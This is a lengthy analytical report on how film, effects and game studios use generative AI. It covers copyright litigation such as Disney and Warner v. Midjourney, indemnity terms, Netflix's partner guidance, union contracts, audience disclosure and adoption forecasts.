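In March 2026 the Supreme Court made contributory infringement claims harder to win in *Cox v. Sony Music*, a case about an internet provider whose customers had shared music illegally. In July Midjourney cited the decision in a request to throw out the contributory claim against it, which *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) compares to a successful move by OpenAI. Midjourney argued that there was no evidence that it had encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to *Discovery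 Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

The studios answered that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that deliberately promote infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). They also said that Midjourney had ignored their vicarious claim (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). In late August, Midjourney called their opposition full of red herrings (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). Even if Midjourney wins this motion, the direct claims will remain.

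The two sides have also fought over evidence. Midjourney wanted documents about the studios' own use of generative AI and every prompt their lawyers had tried on Midjourney. In June 2026 a magistrate judge granted only part of this request, in an order that Tushnet's *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) analyses. The studios must hand over documents, including training datasets, about consumer generative AI that features the characters in the suit. They may withhold the prompts that their lawyers tried but left out of the complaint, and documents about internal tools.

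Midjourney objected that these limits kept it from seeing the documents that would help it most. According to Сизов, it argued that evidence of studios building models for storyboards or brainstorming would show that the whole industry trains AI on unlicensed work. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had called the request a "fishing expedition" and said the studios did not want to stop AI or shut down Midjourney, only to end the copying.

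Tushnet sees a problem with the ruling on prompts. If it matters how hard someone has to work to make a model infringe, the failed attempts are useful evidence, and the order keeps them secret. But the case involves tens of millions of subscriber prompts linked to the studios' works, so the parties can study a sample of those instead.

By late 2026 no court had decided whether Midjourney infringed anything. Under the schedule reported by McKool Smith, a law firm that follows these suits, mediation had to end by 19 August and most evidence-gathering by 21 September. The parties were still arranging the evidence on 29 September, when the magistrate judge approved a procedure for handing over Midjourney's training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney must copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its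 video model into storage that the studios' lawyers control, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing. In mid-October the trial judge had not yet ruled on the request to dismiss the contributory claim.

The transfer could matter more than the arguments about *Cox*. Once the studios' experts have the data, they can search it for particular film frames, which makes it harder to dispute that the model had access to a character. Users of other models have no such record. Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* (2026) noted in July that the main legal questions remain for later proceedings, so a studio planning a film now has to choose its tools before those questions are answered.

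### What an indemnity covers

Studios have long made their suppliers bear copyright risk. Loeb & Loeb explain that effects and post-production companies promise that their work infringes nobody's rights, agree to cover the studio's legal claims if it does (an indemnity), and hold insurance to back that agreement.

The standard click-through terms for AI tools often leave much of the legal risk with the customer. The provider typically supplies the tool "as is", and the customer indemnifies the provider. Any liability the provider has may be capped at the fees the customer paid, or at hundreds or thousands of dollars.

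An effects house can therefore owe its client far more than it can recover from the provider of an AI tool. Suppose it generates a creature with a tool that costs $100 a month, and the creature turns out to resemble another company's. Lawyers and replacement shots cost the client, which owns the film, $3 million. The effects house owes the client that full amount, but the tool's provider owes the effects house at most a year's fees, or $1,200. The figures are invented, but a gap like this could make an effects house more nervous about AI than a client many times its size.

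Large customers can negotiate better terms, and several AI companies offer business customers an indemnity as standard. Such a promise usually means that the provider will defend the customer and pay damages if a third party claims that the output infringes its copyright. The exclusions matter a great deal. Microsoft, for example, requires customers to leave its safety filters on and not to try to generate infringing material. Contracts of this kind commonly exclude:

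- output that the customer has altered or combined with other material
- claims that arise from pictures the customer uploaded as references
- use of the output as a trademark.

An effects house routinely does almost all of this. It composites a generated creature into a plate, adjusts its colour, adds a shadow and feeds the model reference art to keep the creature consistent. The provider could argue that the final image is no longer the output it promised to cover.

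Even a generous indemnity doesn't give the studio a copyright in the creature, and it may not cover the losses from a missed release date. Suppose generating the creature saves $300,000 but carries a 1 in 100 chance of a dispute that costs $50 million in delays. The average loss is $500,000, which is more than the saving. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the average loss falls to $50,000 and the saving looks attractive. A studio can't easily tell which probability is closer to the truth, because it doesn't know what the model was trained on.

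Loeb & Loeb suggest that a content company with a large contract may be able to protect the small effects houses it hires by lending them some of its accounts, so that they work under its terms.

### One creature used in three ways

An artist designing the creature that crosses the street behind the actor might ask a model for "a six-legged animal with a heron's neck and grey, cracked skin", and the director might love the first picture. What the studio can own, and who could sue it, would then depend on how the production uses that picture.

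| Use of the picture | Can the studio own the creature's look in the United States? | Could someone sue over a resemblance? |
|---|---|---|
| Previsualisation only | Hardly matters, unless the final design follows the picture | Yes, in principle, but few outsiders would ever see it |
| Redrawn by an artist | Yes, as far as the artist's own additions go | Yes, if the resemblance survives |
| On screen as generated | Probably not, although the film as a whole has a copyright | Yes, and everyone can see it |

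In the first case, the picture appears only in a rough cut that the production later deletes. But the team may unintentionally copy its design into the finished film. If the modellers build a creature with six legs and a heron's neck because the director has grown attached to those features, the film will contain the generated creature in another form.

A faithful 3D copy of the picture would add little that the studio could own. An artist who redraws the creature can add much more, for example by moving the legs so that it can plausibly walk, giving it a scar and a folding crest, and changing the skin into plates. The studio then owns the crest, the scar and the particular pattern of plates, but not the generated features that remain. A rival could still make another grey animal with a heron's neck. Animators add more expression through the creature's movement, and writers may give it a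 name and a history, which also help make it a protectable character.

Redrawing is less useful against a lawsuit. If the first picture looked like a creature from another company's game, a careful redrawing would still look like it, and an altered copy can also infringe. The artist would have to notice the resemblance to remove it, and people on the team may not know the game.

Redrawing the picture enough to give the studio a copyright may also cancel the provider's indemnity, if the contract covers only unaltered output. A producer may therefore have to choose between owning the creature and keeping the indemnity.

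When a production puts an AI-generated creature on screen unaltered, the studio has the weakest claim to ownership and the greatest potential loss. When it registers the film, it must also disclose the creature to the Copyright Office and exclude it from the claim, as applicants must do with any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. Competitors could then use the public record to find the unprotected material.

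A producer may not care who owns a generated creature that only crosses a street for two seconds. Loeb & Loeb report that participants at their roundtable in April 2026 were more comfortable with generated elements in the background than with ones central to the story or the merchandise. That makes sense for ownership, because a background creature is unlikely to be sold as a toy. Keeping an element in the background helps less with infringement, since the chair that led to a claim over *12 Monkeys* was also part of the scenery.

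### The two uses that studios treat as low-risk

Luminate reported in December 2025 that major studios restricted generative AI for most production work, with two main exceptions. Studios allowed it for temporary previsualisation material, often called "ideation". They also allowed it in post-production if it only changed existing footage and the performer consented, for example to make an actor look younger or to match lip movements to a dubbed voice.

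Luminate explains the first exception by saying studios don't need rights to material they won't copyright or distribute. That is correct about ownership, but a private copy can still infringe someone else's copyright, because the owner of the copyright in a character has the exclusive right to copy it as well as to show it in public. Disney made this argument in the 1980s against Filmation, which was preparing its own Pinocchio film. Filmation had produced only preparatory material such as storyboards, but the federal court in Los Angeles let the claim go ahead, holding that interim copies count as copies.

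So temporary use is low-risk mainly because outsiders rarely find out and the damage is small. The risk could rise if a leak or a lawsuit exposed a production's files. The June order in the Midjourney case spared the studios from handing over documents about internal AI use, but the magistrate judge decided only what evidence was relevant, not whether internal use is lawful.

The law supports the second exception more strongly. The studio already owns the footage, and the Copyright Office holds that merely assistive use of AI leaves the copyright intact. A denoiser is also unlikely to produce a character from another company's film, because it starts from a nearly finished picture.

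Luminate's second category, which covers changes to existing footage, is safe for denoising and small repairs, but becomes less safe the more the model invents. A model that makes an actor look 30 years younger generates a new face and places it in old footage. A model that adds a generated creature to a street also changes existing footage, but legally this is the on-screen case, with the same doubts about ownership and resemblance. Under US copyright law, protection depends on how much of the expression came from a person, regardless of whether a camera was involved.

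### Whether studios can manage the risk

Some lawyers think the obstacles are shrinking. Loeb & Loeb found that legal departments at film and game companies were finding more ways to approve AI use, and that AI providers were increasingly willing to negotiate. Netflix has used generative AI across about 300 releases, according to eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026). Netflix has a lot to lose, so it presumably thinks it can contain the risk for at least some purposes.

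Studios can start by choosing a model trained on licensed material. Luminate reports that Adobe, Getty Images, Shutterstock, Moonvalley and Bria offer models they describe as commercially safe. Using one greatly reduces the risk that a studio will lose the tool because of a lawsuit over its training data. It probably also makes accidental copies less likely, because a model trained on few pictures of Darth Vader has less to copy from.

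Luminate doubts that this is enough. The people who supplied the training pictures may have agreed to some uses and not others, and the model's licence rarely lists which. A studio's own archive doesn't solve the problem either. A studio may own an old film but lack the right to generate new scenes with the lead actor's face or a guest artist's design, because those people agreed only to that film. Many fine-tuned models are also built on a general model that someone else trained on scraped pictures.

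A licence for the training data also doesn't establish ownership of the output. In the United States, if the artist contributes only a prompt, images from a model trained on fully licensed data have no more copyright protection than images from Midjourney.

An effects house already saves each version of a shot in its database, and ComfyUI can save the whole graph of steps behind a picture. Together with the artist's sketches, these records can show what the person did and what the model did. Loeb & Loeb report that many companies are developing procedures to help creative teams recognise the line.

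The same files can hurt a studio in court. A log that shows an artist asking for "something like the creature in that other film" is strong evidence of copying, and if the infringement was deliberate, the maximum statutory damages under US law can rise from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. The studios suing Midjourney could keep their unused prompts secret because lawyers had prepared those prompts for a lawsuit, but an artist's everyday prompts would normally have no such protection. A studio also can't learn from its records how much human work is enough for copyright protection, because the Copyright Office judges each case separately.

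The most recent argument for optimism is an agreement between Hollywood and one of the AI companies it had threatened. In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released the video model Seedance 2.0, and a generated video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop spread widely. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the MPA had never sent one to a major AI company before.

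Six months later, on 17 August, the Motion Picture Association and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding. It covers Seedance and the image model Seedream on services such as TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* adds that Seedance 2.5, the version used for Contanimation's Don Quixote film, already has stronger safeguards.

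A filter that blocks famous characters helps a production avoid some of the worst accidents. The agreement between ByteDance and the MPA also shows that the studios will negotiate with an AI company without first winning in court. But the two parties haven't disclosed what the safeguards are, so outsiders can't test whether they work as agreed. eWeek notes that the agreement mainly concerns how people use the models and doesn't resolve the disputes over training data, licensing or payment.

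The agreement also offers little to a studio that wants to use Seedance footage in a film, because ByteDance and the MPA have announced no licence or indemnity for such users. Filters are likely to work best for well-known characters such as Darth Vader, many of which belong to companies the MPA represents. An effects house is more likely to accidentally copy an obscure creature from an independent game or an illustrator's portfolio. The illustrator is not a party to the agreement and can still sue.

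## What do studios, clients and unions allow?

Fifteen percent of Animum's respondents work at studios that ban generative AI completely. At other studios, an artist who wants to use it may need permission from an employer, a client or an actor, and sometimes from all three.

Sostav doesn't name the studios with bans or say what the bans cover. One public example is Games Workshop, the British maker of the Warhammer tabletop games. Its chief executive, Kevin Rountree, told investors in January 2026 that the company allows neither AI-generated content nor AI in its design processes. He also complained that AI seemed to arrive on the company's phones and laptops whether the company wanted it or not. So even this strict ban applies mainly to creative work, and other staff, such as accountants, may use AI regularly without noticing. Some of Animum's respondents may also have called their studio's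 ban complete when it applied mainly to creative work.

A studio may also be enforcing someone else's ban. Effects houses work under their clients' rules, and Netflix has published its own.

### Netflix's rules for its suppliers

Netflix issued guidance on generative AI to its production partners in August 2025. It applies to filmmakers, production companies and vendors, including effects houses. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* reproduces most of the guidance, and Willison (2025) quoted the main principles in the same words that November.

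Partners must tell their contact at Netflix about any intended use of generative AI, however harmless. They then check the plan against five principles:

- The output doesn't recreate identifiable features of material that someone else owns.
- The tool doesn't store production material, reuse it or train on it.
- Where possible, the tool runs in an "enterprise-secured environment", such as a business account that keeps uploads private.
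- The generated material is temporary and won't be part of what the partner delivers.
- AI doesn't replace or create a performance, or do work that a union contract covers, without consent.

If the plan meets all five, the partner may only need to tell its Netflix contact. If the plan fails any of them, or the partner is unsure, the partner has to ask Netflix for guidance first. Netflix requires written approval for anything that involves final deliverables, a performer's likeness, personal data or other people's intellectual property.

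Production use of generative AI nearly always fails the fourth principle, because it is meant to make something for release. But Netflix often approves it. *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) reports that most of this work took place in post-production, where Netflix wants complex shots faster and at lower cost. The count of titles can't show how many requests Netflix refused.

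The rules on confidential material are stricter. Without explicit approval, nobody may put unreleased assets, scripts, production images or personal details of the cast and crew into an AI tool. Partners may not train a model on an artist's past work to imitate the artist's style without clearing the rights. Broadcast notes that Netflix has enterprise agreements covering some tools. An artist might therefore get permission to put a frame into one program but not into another that produces much the same picture.

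Netflix also requires written approval for AI-generated main characters, key visual elements and settings that are central to the story. Its example is a second killer doll to stand beside the one in *Squid Game*. It also warns partners not to prompt for a character with "Meryl Streep's nose" without permission.

According to Cartoon Brew, mood boards, concept sketches and background details such as incidental posters may need little oversight. The exception for posters is hard to reconcile with the rule about temporary material, because a background poster appears in the finished film. A producer apparently has to judge whether the poster matters to the story.

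Actors must give explicit, documented consent before anyone makes a digital copy of their face or voice. Netflix also urges caution with edits that change the emotion or intent of a performance, such as altering an actor's lip movements to fit a new line. It tells partners to avoid fake footage that viewers could mistake for real events, even in the background.

For the creature that crosses the street behind the actor, the rules work out roughly as follows:

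| What the artists want to do | What they need from Netflix |
|---|---|
| Generate a mood board of six-legged animals from a text prompt | Usually nothing more than telling the contact |
| Upload a frame of the street to try out a look | Explicit approval, because the frame is unreleased |
| Put a generated poster on a wall | Probably nothing more than telling the contact, if the poster doesn't matter to the story |
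| Put the generated creature in the finished shot | Written approval |
| Change the actor's lips to fit a new line | Written approval, and probably the actor's consent |

### Who decides on an effects shot

Netflix applies the same principles to custom workflows that an effects house builds from several tools or models. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* adds that vendors must meet Netflix's standards at every stage of the pipeline. A ComfyUI graph that otherwise runs on the house's own computers could break the confidentiality rule if one node sends pictures to an online service.

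Suppose an artist at the house wants to use AI to generate the dust that the creature kicks up. Even if the supervisor likes the test and the technical staff have approved the model, the house still has to ask the production, and someone has to get an answer from Netflix. If the house has hired a cheaper company to cut out the actor, the house also needs to know what software that company uses.

Suppose the house has four clients, and one of them forbids generative AI altogether. The house could keep separate tools for that client's shots, or it could ban generative AI on all its work. With a full ban, its artists could truthfully report in a survey that their studio bans generative AI, even though its managers would like to use it. Sostav's summary doesn't separate bans of this kind from bans that a studio chose for itself.

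Games Workshop's ban extends to unauthorised AI use outside the company, so a video game studio with a Warhammer licence could face much the same problem as an effects house.

Clients can't easily check whether their suppliers obey. In Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*, Lezama, a copyright litigator, says Netflix's AI guidance can reduce its legal risk, but its success depends on whether partners comply. Tubefilter (2025) notes that studios caught with generated content have often blamed contractors or said they knew nothing about it. Netflix can't claim ignorance as easily when it requires partners to report AI use, though the requirement also makes it easier to blame a contractor that stays silent.

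### What writers and screen actors won

Film companies have also made promises to the unions about AI. The WGA (2026) announced that the screenwriters' current contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030 and that members ratified it with 90.38 percent in favour. Most of its AI terms date from the 2023 contract, which followed a long strike.

According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, text generated by a model doesn't count as "literary material" under the contract. A writer hired to fix a generated screenplay is therefore treated as its first writer, with the corresponding pay and credit. Without this rule, a company could pay that writer only for a rewrite, which costs less than an original script. The company must also tell writers if anything it gives them contains AI-generated material. Writers may use AI themselves if the company agrees, but the company can't make them.

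The 2026 contract added one duty for companies, which must now notify the union in writing if they license writers' scripts, or the films and series based on them, to train a commercial generative model. The union can then ask for a discussion, which may include payment for writers, according to the WGA's summary of the deal. The contract gives the union no veto and guarantees no payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary fairly light on AI.

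Actors got more in their own four-year contract, which members of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, ratified with 91.4 percent in favour, Screen Daily reports. It took effect on 1 July 2026. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the AI terms, most of which concern digital replicas (digital copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness).

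Producers can now build a replica of an actor from the film's own footage, without scanning the actor. The new contract gives these replicas the same protection as scanned ones. Producers may use a replica to alter a scene without fresh consent if they stay within what the actor performed or what the script contained. The contract closes a gap in this rule by defining "the script" as a version the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene. A producer who writes an extra line six months later needs the actor's consent to have the replica speak it.

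Other terms concern pay and control:

- If a producer uses a replica that it didn't create, the actor gets at least the daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for later showings) where a live performance would have earned them.
- For films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027, producers need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica. The previous contract let them do this without asking.
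- Producers must have a business reason they can state before they ask to scan someone, although they needn't volunteer it.
- During a strike, producers can't use a replica for work that needs the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do in person.

The contract has separate rules for wholly invented performers, which it calls "synthetics". Producers have agreed that they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film (also quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*). They must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. If they break these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human actor would have earned.

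That threat could be expensive, but the definition of a synthetic is narrow. A generated figure counts only if it gives the clear impression of being a real performer, the producer has hired nobody for the role, and no human supplies the voice. The six-legged creature isn't a synthetic because nobody would take it for an actor. A generated shopkeeper voiced by a human actor also seems to fall outside the definition, although no actor appears on screen.

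The rules on training have another gap. Producers must notify the actors' union if an outside company pays for performances to train a generative model that it sells to the public. AI Magazine (2026) reports that many major studios are using their own film libraries to train closed, in-house systems. As the talent agents summarise it, the notice rule wouldn't apply to those systems.

### What game performers won

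Video game performers have a separate contract, reached after they went on strike. SAG-AFTRA members approved it in July 2025 with 95.04 percent in favour, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*, and it runs until the end of October 2028.

Under this contract, an employer needs the performer's consent in a separate document or a specially signed rider. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that the document must describe the intended use in reasonable detail, including whether the replica will generate speech in real time, like a chatbot, and whether it will have to use profanity or racial slurs. For most uses, an employer can't obtain consent for future games when it first hires the performer. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* adds that consent lapses if the use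 no longer matches the description, or if the union goes on strike.

The performer earns one session fee for every 300 lines generated with their replica, at about ten words per line. If a studio generates 6,000 lines for an innkeeper, it owes 20 session fees for roughly 60,000 words. Within 90 days of release, the studio must also report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. Without this report, a performer would have trouble knowing how many lines the studio generated.

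The game contract exempts most assistive AI, so studios can clean up noise, adjust pitch or timing and rig characters without asking for consent. It is weaker than the new film contract on fees for some replicas. According to Davis+Gilbert, if a game company makes a replica from non-union recordings or by typing a performer's name into a generator, the two sides negotiate the fee freely unless the replica speaks in real time. The film contract now sets a minimum fee for the equivalent case.

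### Whom the contracts leave out

These contracts bind only the companies that signed them or that a bargaining body represents. The writers' agreement, for example, is between the union and an alliance of producers acting for a list of named companies (WGA, 2026). AI Magazine points out that a production company can move effects work to a country with no equivalent rules, where an effects house might scan a background performer and reuse the scan in several projects.

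This worry is strongest for productions outside the union system. On a film covered by the actors' contract, the producer must restrict access to replicas and protect them from copying. The producer usually remains responsible even if it transfers ownership of a replica to another company. Extras on films without that contract have to rely on local law and the release form.

Netflix's guidance fills part of the gap. StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production* notes that the company operates in 190 countries, many of them beyond the reach of Hollywood unions. Netflix's rule on consent for replicas applies to partners there too. But Netflix alone wrote the guidance and can change it, and an extra in a country without a union contract can't take Netflix to arbitration under it.

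None of the three contracts covers the modellers, riggers and compositors who make effects and games. Narayan and colleagues observe that unions have framed generative AI as a threat particularly to "above-the-line" workers, those with the main creative roles, such as writers and lead actors. Some artists do have unions. In-house effects crews at Marvel and Disney voted in 2023 to join IATSE, the film technicians' union. The Animation Guild bargains for many animators around Los Angeles, but most of the effects houses discussed in this report are elsewhere.

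Artists can, for example, lose credit for their work. A person helped make the AI-generated backgrounds in Netflix's 2023 Japanese short *Dog and Boy*, but the credits listed the background designer as "AI (+Human)".

### Telling the audience

Players have a little more information about AI use than filmgoers. Since January 2024, Valve, which runs the large PC game store Steam, has required developers to declare their use of generative AI and to distinguish material generated during development from material the game generates during play. For the second kind, they must also explain how they will prevent illegal content. Valve publishes much of this information on the game's store page.

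In January 2026 Valve reworded Steam's AI disclosure form. It now covers material that players see or hear, such as artwork, sound, writing and translation, and Valve says efficiency tools are not its focus. A studio can therefore use a coding assistant every day without a label on its game. Code was the most common use of AI in Vivrato's interviews, so Steam's labels will leave out much of studios' AI use.

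Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, argued in November 2025 that such labels make no sense for game stores because nearly all future games will involve AI. Epic runs a store that competes with Steam, but Vivrato's figures support his argument. If a label covered any AI use, 94 percent of the studios in that study would need one, and buyers would learn almost nothing from it about how the games differ.

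Valve's narrower rule addresses much of this objection. Far fewer of GDC's respondents generated assets with AI than used it at all, so a label for generated assets would probably separate games much better than a label for AI in general. But the narrower label still puts a game with one generated poster in the same category as one that is entirely generated. Buyers have to read the description, which the developer writes, to tell them apart.

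Studios can also leave AI material in a finished game by mistake. *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, one of the most praised games of 2025, went on sale with a few AI-generated textures that its makers had meant as placeholders. The studio soon replaced them, but the Indie Game Awards later withdrew two prizes from the game over its use of AI.

In *AI & the Film Industry*, Hannan (2026) proposes that the Motion Picture Association add an AI rating to its age ratings for films. A film that used AI only for repetitive tasks would get a low rating, and a film with whole AI-generated images or sequences would get a higher one. Hannan concedes that AI and ordinary computer graphics are becoming hard to separate. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022) used tools from the AI company Runway for rotoscoping and attracted little criticism.

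A rating based on the amount of AI might miss what bothers people. *The Brutalist* used AI to adjust its two lead actors' Hungarian pronunciation. This was a small part of a very long film, but it caused a public argument because it changed performances that were up for awards. In a British YouGov poll that Hannan cites, 48 percent found AI in filmmaking acceptable and 39 percent didn't. Most accepted it for dubbing and visual effects, but far fewer accepted generated characters. In Luminate polling reported by Advanced Television, 46 percent of film and TV consumers were uncomfortable with AI copies of actors, compared with 30 percent for AI illustrations in animation. A short list of uses, with one line for performances and another for backgrounds, would probably help viewers more than a single grade.

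Someone would also have to check the answers. Early viewers of the comedy *Stop! That! Train!* suspected that it used AI, partly because the credits named an effects company called Acme AI. The director, Adam Shankman, replied that the film had "ZERO shots conceived by AI". His statement doesn't rule out AI use, because a model can generate part of a shot that an artist conceived. The effects company's files might show whether this happened, but a rating board would have to collect such files from every supplier on every film.

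### Using AI without asking

Personal use can be much more common than production use without anyone breaking a rule. Of Animum's 100 respondents, 63 use AI and 85 work at studios without a complete ban, so all the users could be among those 85. At most, all 15 people under a ban could be using AI anyway, which would make them about a quarter of the users.

The strongest evidence is for permitted use that doesn't end up in the film or game. Animum's respondents use AI mainly for scripts and technical chores, and most studios in the Wharton interviews started by giving individual employees access to it. But even office tasks can cause disputes. The WGA tells writers to refuse AI transcription when they pitch ideas, because a transcript would give the company written material for free.

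Trials also account for some of the gap. According to Luminate, studios commonly keep some AI tools off client projects. An artist who tests one of these tools uses AI at work, but the client's film contains no AI output from the test. Nobody has published figures on how many artists do this.

It is plausible that some people use AI without approval, but the evidence is weak. When a studio blames a contractor for generated content, the contractor may have broken the rules, or the studio may have known about it. Some GDC respondents who used generative AI but reported no use at their company may be hiding it from an employer, but the survey doesn't show how many. Sostav's summary of the Animum survey mentions no question about permission.

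Some people may break a rule without realising it. Netflix wants to hear about any intended use of generative AI, and its definition includes tools that generate text. An artist who asks a chatbot for a script to rename 400 files probably wouldn't think of reporting it. If the artist pastes in file names that contain the title of an unannounced series, the chatbot's provider also receives that title.

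## Will AI be part of big-budget production by 2031?

Sostav reports that 85% of Animum's respondents expect AI to be integrated into the production processes of high-budget films and games by 2031. It doesn't specify how much AI counts as integration, how many productions must use it or how much a production must cost to qualify, so anyone checking the forecast would have to decide these things.

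### What would have to be true

The forecast could mean only that one department regularly uses one AI tool, such as a denoiser that runs after every render, or it could mean that the finished film or game contains AI-generated material. Either reading could apply to a few big productions or to most of them.

| What would have to be true | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most big-budget productions use an AI tool in at least one department | Very probably true |
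| A few big-budget productions contain generated material | True |
| Most big-budget productions contain some generated material | Unknown |
| Generated material makes up much of the finished work in most of them | Not true |

Vivrato's interviews, covered by VGC, support the weak reading for games because nearly all the studios used some AI. It would also be hard to find a big effects film that used no AI, even for denoising.

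A few productions already pass the stronger test. Activision has stated on Steam since February 2025 that it uses generative AI tools to help make some of the assets in *Call of Duty*. One earlier game in that series cost more than $700 million, according to a court filing.

Animum's respondents may have meant more than this. If the 17 percent figure describes respondents, at least 68 of the 85 who expect AI by 2031 know of no production use at their own studio. Most of them presumably expect their workplace to change.

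### Acquisitions, partnerships and jobs

In early March 2026 Netflix bought InterPositive, a company that the actor and director Ben Affleck had co-founded to build AI tools for film production. The tools handle tasks such as edits, lighting and background swaps, according to TheWrap. InterPositive had fewer than 20 employees, and eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) gives the price as $587 million.

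Other companies followed. Lionsgate took a stake in the AI video company Runway in early June, and Google invested in the independent studio A24 a few days later. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Amazon ordered three AI-animated series in May through a fund for creators. Such deals show that the buyers expect to use AI, but they could still make an expensive film without any of the tools they paid for.

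The five older Hollywood majors (Paramount, Universal, Sony, Disney and Warner Bros.) had officially stayed out of this shift when eNCA published its article in July, but their job advertisements suggest that some of them were more active. Bahamonde reports a Los Angeles Times count of about 250 vacancies at those five companies, Netflix and Amazon MGM, of which almost 30 concerned AI.

Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies*, which quotes the newspaper's article at length, reports that Disney, Netflix and Amazon wanted people for creative work such as effects, animation, sound and dubbing. Advertisements from Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony suggested an interest in marketing, distribution and audience analysis. At Disney, ILM was looking for supervisors to develop new production workflows, and Skywalker Sound apparently wanted to build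 its own models for soundtracks and voices. No studio advertised for people to build AI that writes scripts or replaces actors.

At least three of the Disney jobs were in content security, which includes protection against piracy, so the share of vacancies that could put AI into a film is below 12 percent. A single count also can't show whether hiring is growing. One hint that it is comes from TechFeed, which notes that Netflix's position of "Manager, Generative Workflows" did not exist a year earlier. Netflix wrote in the job advertisement that the industry was full of plans for generative AI but that few had held up in real production.

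### What AI added to recent films

*Young Washington*, a 2026 film starring Ben Kingsley, used AI to create the settings around its actors. Wonder Project, the company of director and producer Jon Erwin, had formed a joint venture with the AI company Luma, called Innovative Dreams, to develop the method. The actors perform without a green screen or motion-capture suits, and a model then generates the surroundings. eNCA reports that the crew can see the new background minutes after filming a scene.

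That speed helps with the problem of control. In an ordinary effects pipeline, the director may not see the actor and the finished street together until weeks later, after the crew has gone home. With a same-day preview, the director can ask for another take.

*Young Washington* had taken more than $40 million at the box office by July, double its production budget. Cinemas usually keep about half of ticket sales, so the film had roughly earned back what it cost to make, excluding marketing. But a budget of about $20 million is small by Hollywood standards, so it wouldn't count towards a forecast about big-budget production.

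The producer Ryan Kavanaugh makes a much larger claim about *Bitcoin*, a Doug Liman film with Casey Affleck and Gal Gadot. Actors worked on a physical stage, and 150 AI specialists at Kavanaugh's company, Acme Studios, created the locations and lighting. According to Фильм Про's *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ*, a Russian summary of a Variety feature, Kavanaugh says that AI cut the budget from an expected $200 million to $70 million, and that costs such as crew, equipment and locations fell from $130 million to $35 million.

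Those costs account for $95 million of the $130 million saving. The other $35 million must have come from the rest of the budget, which would normally pay mainly for the lead actors, director, writers and producers. Generated scenery doesn't obviously lower their fees. Nobody made the $200 million version, so its cost can't be checked, and Kavanaugh has an incentive to overstate the saving because he is selling a production method.

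Jed Weintrob, whose company 30 Ninjas also worked on *Bitcoin*, says the film's world would have been almost impossible to finance without AI. If he is right, the realistic alternative to spending $70 million was a smaller film or none, so AI made an ambitious film possible but may not have saved any money.

Netflix's examples have the same ambiguity. Girish Balakrishnan, a senior director at the company, has described AI-generated crowds of football fans in the Brazilian series *Brasil 70* and AI-generated establishing shots for fight scenes in *Glory*, an Indian thriller about boxers. Netflix said that productions would otherwise have left such sequences out, according to Consequence's *Netflix Used Generative AI in Almost 300 Titles*. Even cheap shots add to the cost of a series if they don't replace other work.

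Netflix also says it used AI to make 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast and at half the cost (Fortune, 2026). If every minute of a 90-minute film cost the same, halving the cost of 17 minutes would reduce the total by about 9 percent. The real saving could be larger, because AI is most attractive for the most expensive scenes.

*Ramayana*, an Indian epic in two parts, fits Animum's question better. Sánchez (2026) includes it among the most prominent commercial films that use generative AI. Its producer, Namit Malhotra, then also chief executive of DNEG, said in 2025 that the two parts would cost about $500 million.

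### What EA and Ubisoft have released

EA and Ubisoft, two of the companies named in coverage of the Animum survey, both have public AI programmes. EA used AI to make *College Football 25*, released in July 2024. Software turned photographs of players into 3D heads, which artists then corrected. EA's chief executive, Andrew Wilson, told investors that the company could not have produced the game's 150 stadiums and more than 11,000 player likenesses without AI.

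This is production use at scale, in a game that sold very well. The work suited AI because each head had a photograph to match and no director had strong opinions about how a reserve player's face should look.

EA's newer plans go further. In October 2025, EA announced a partnership with Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The two companies planned to start with tools that make realistic surface materials, such as cloth and metal, and a system that sketches whole 3D environments from prompts. In the announcement, they did not name any game that would use these tools.

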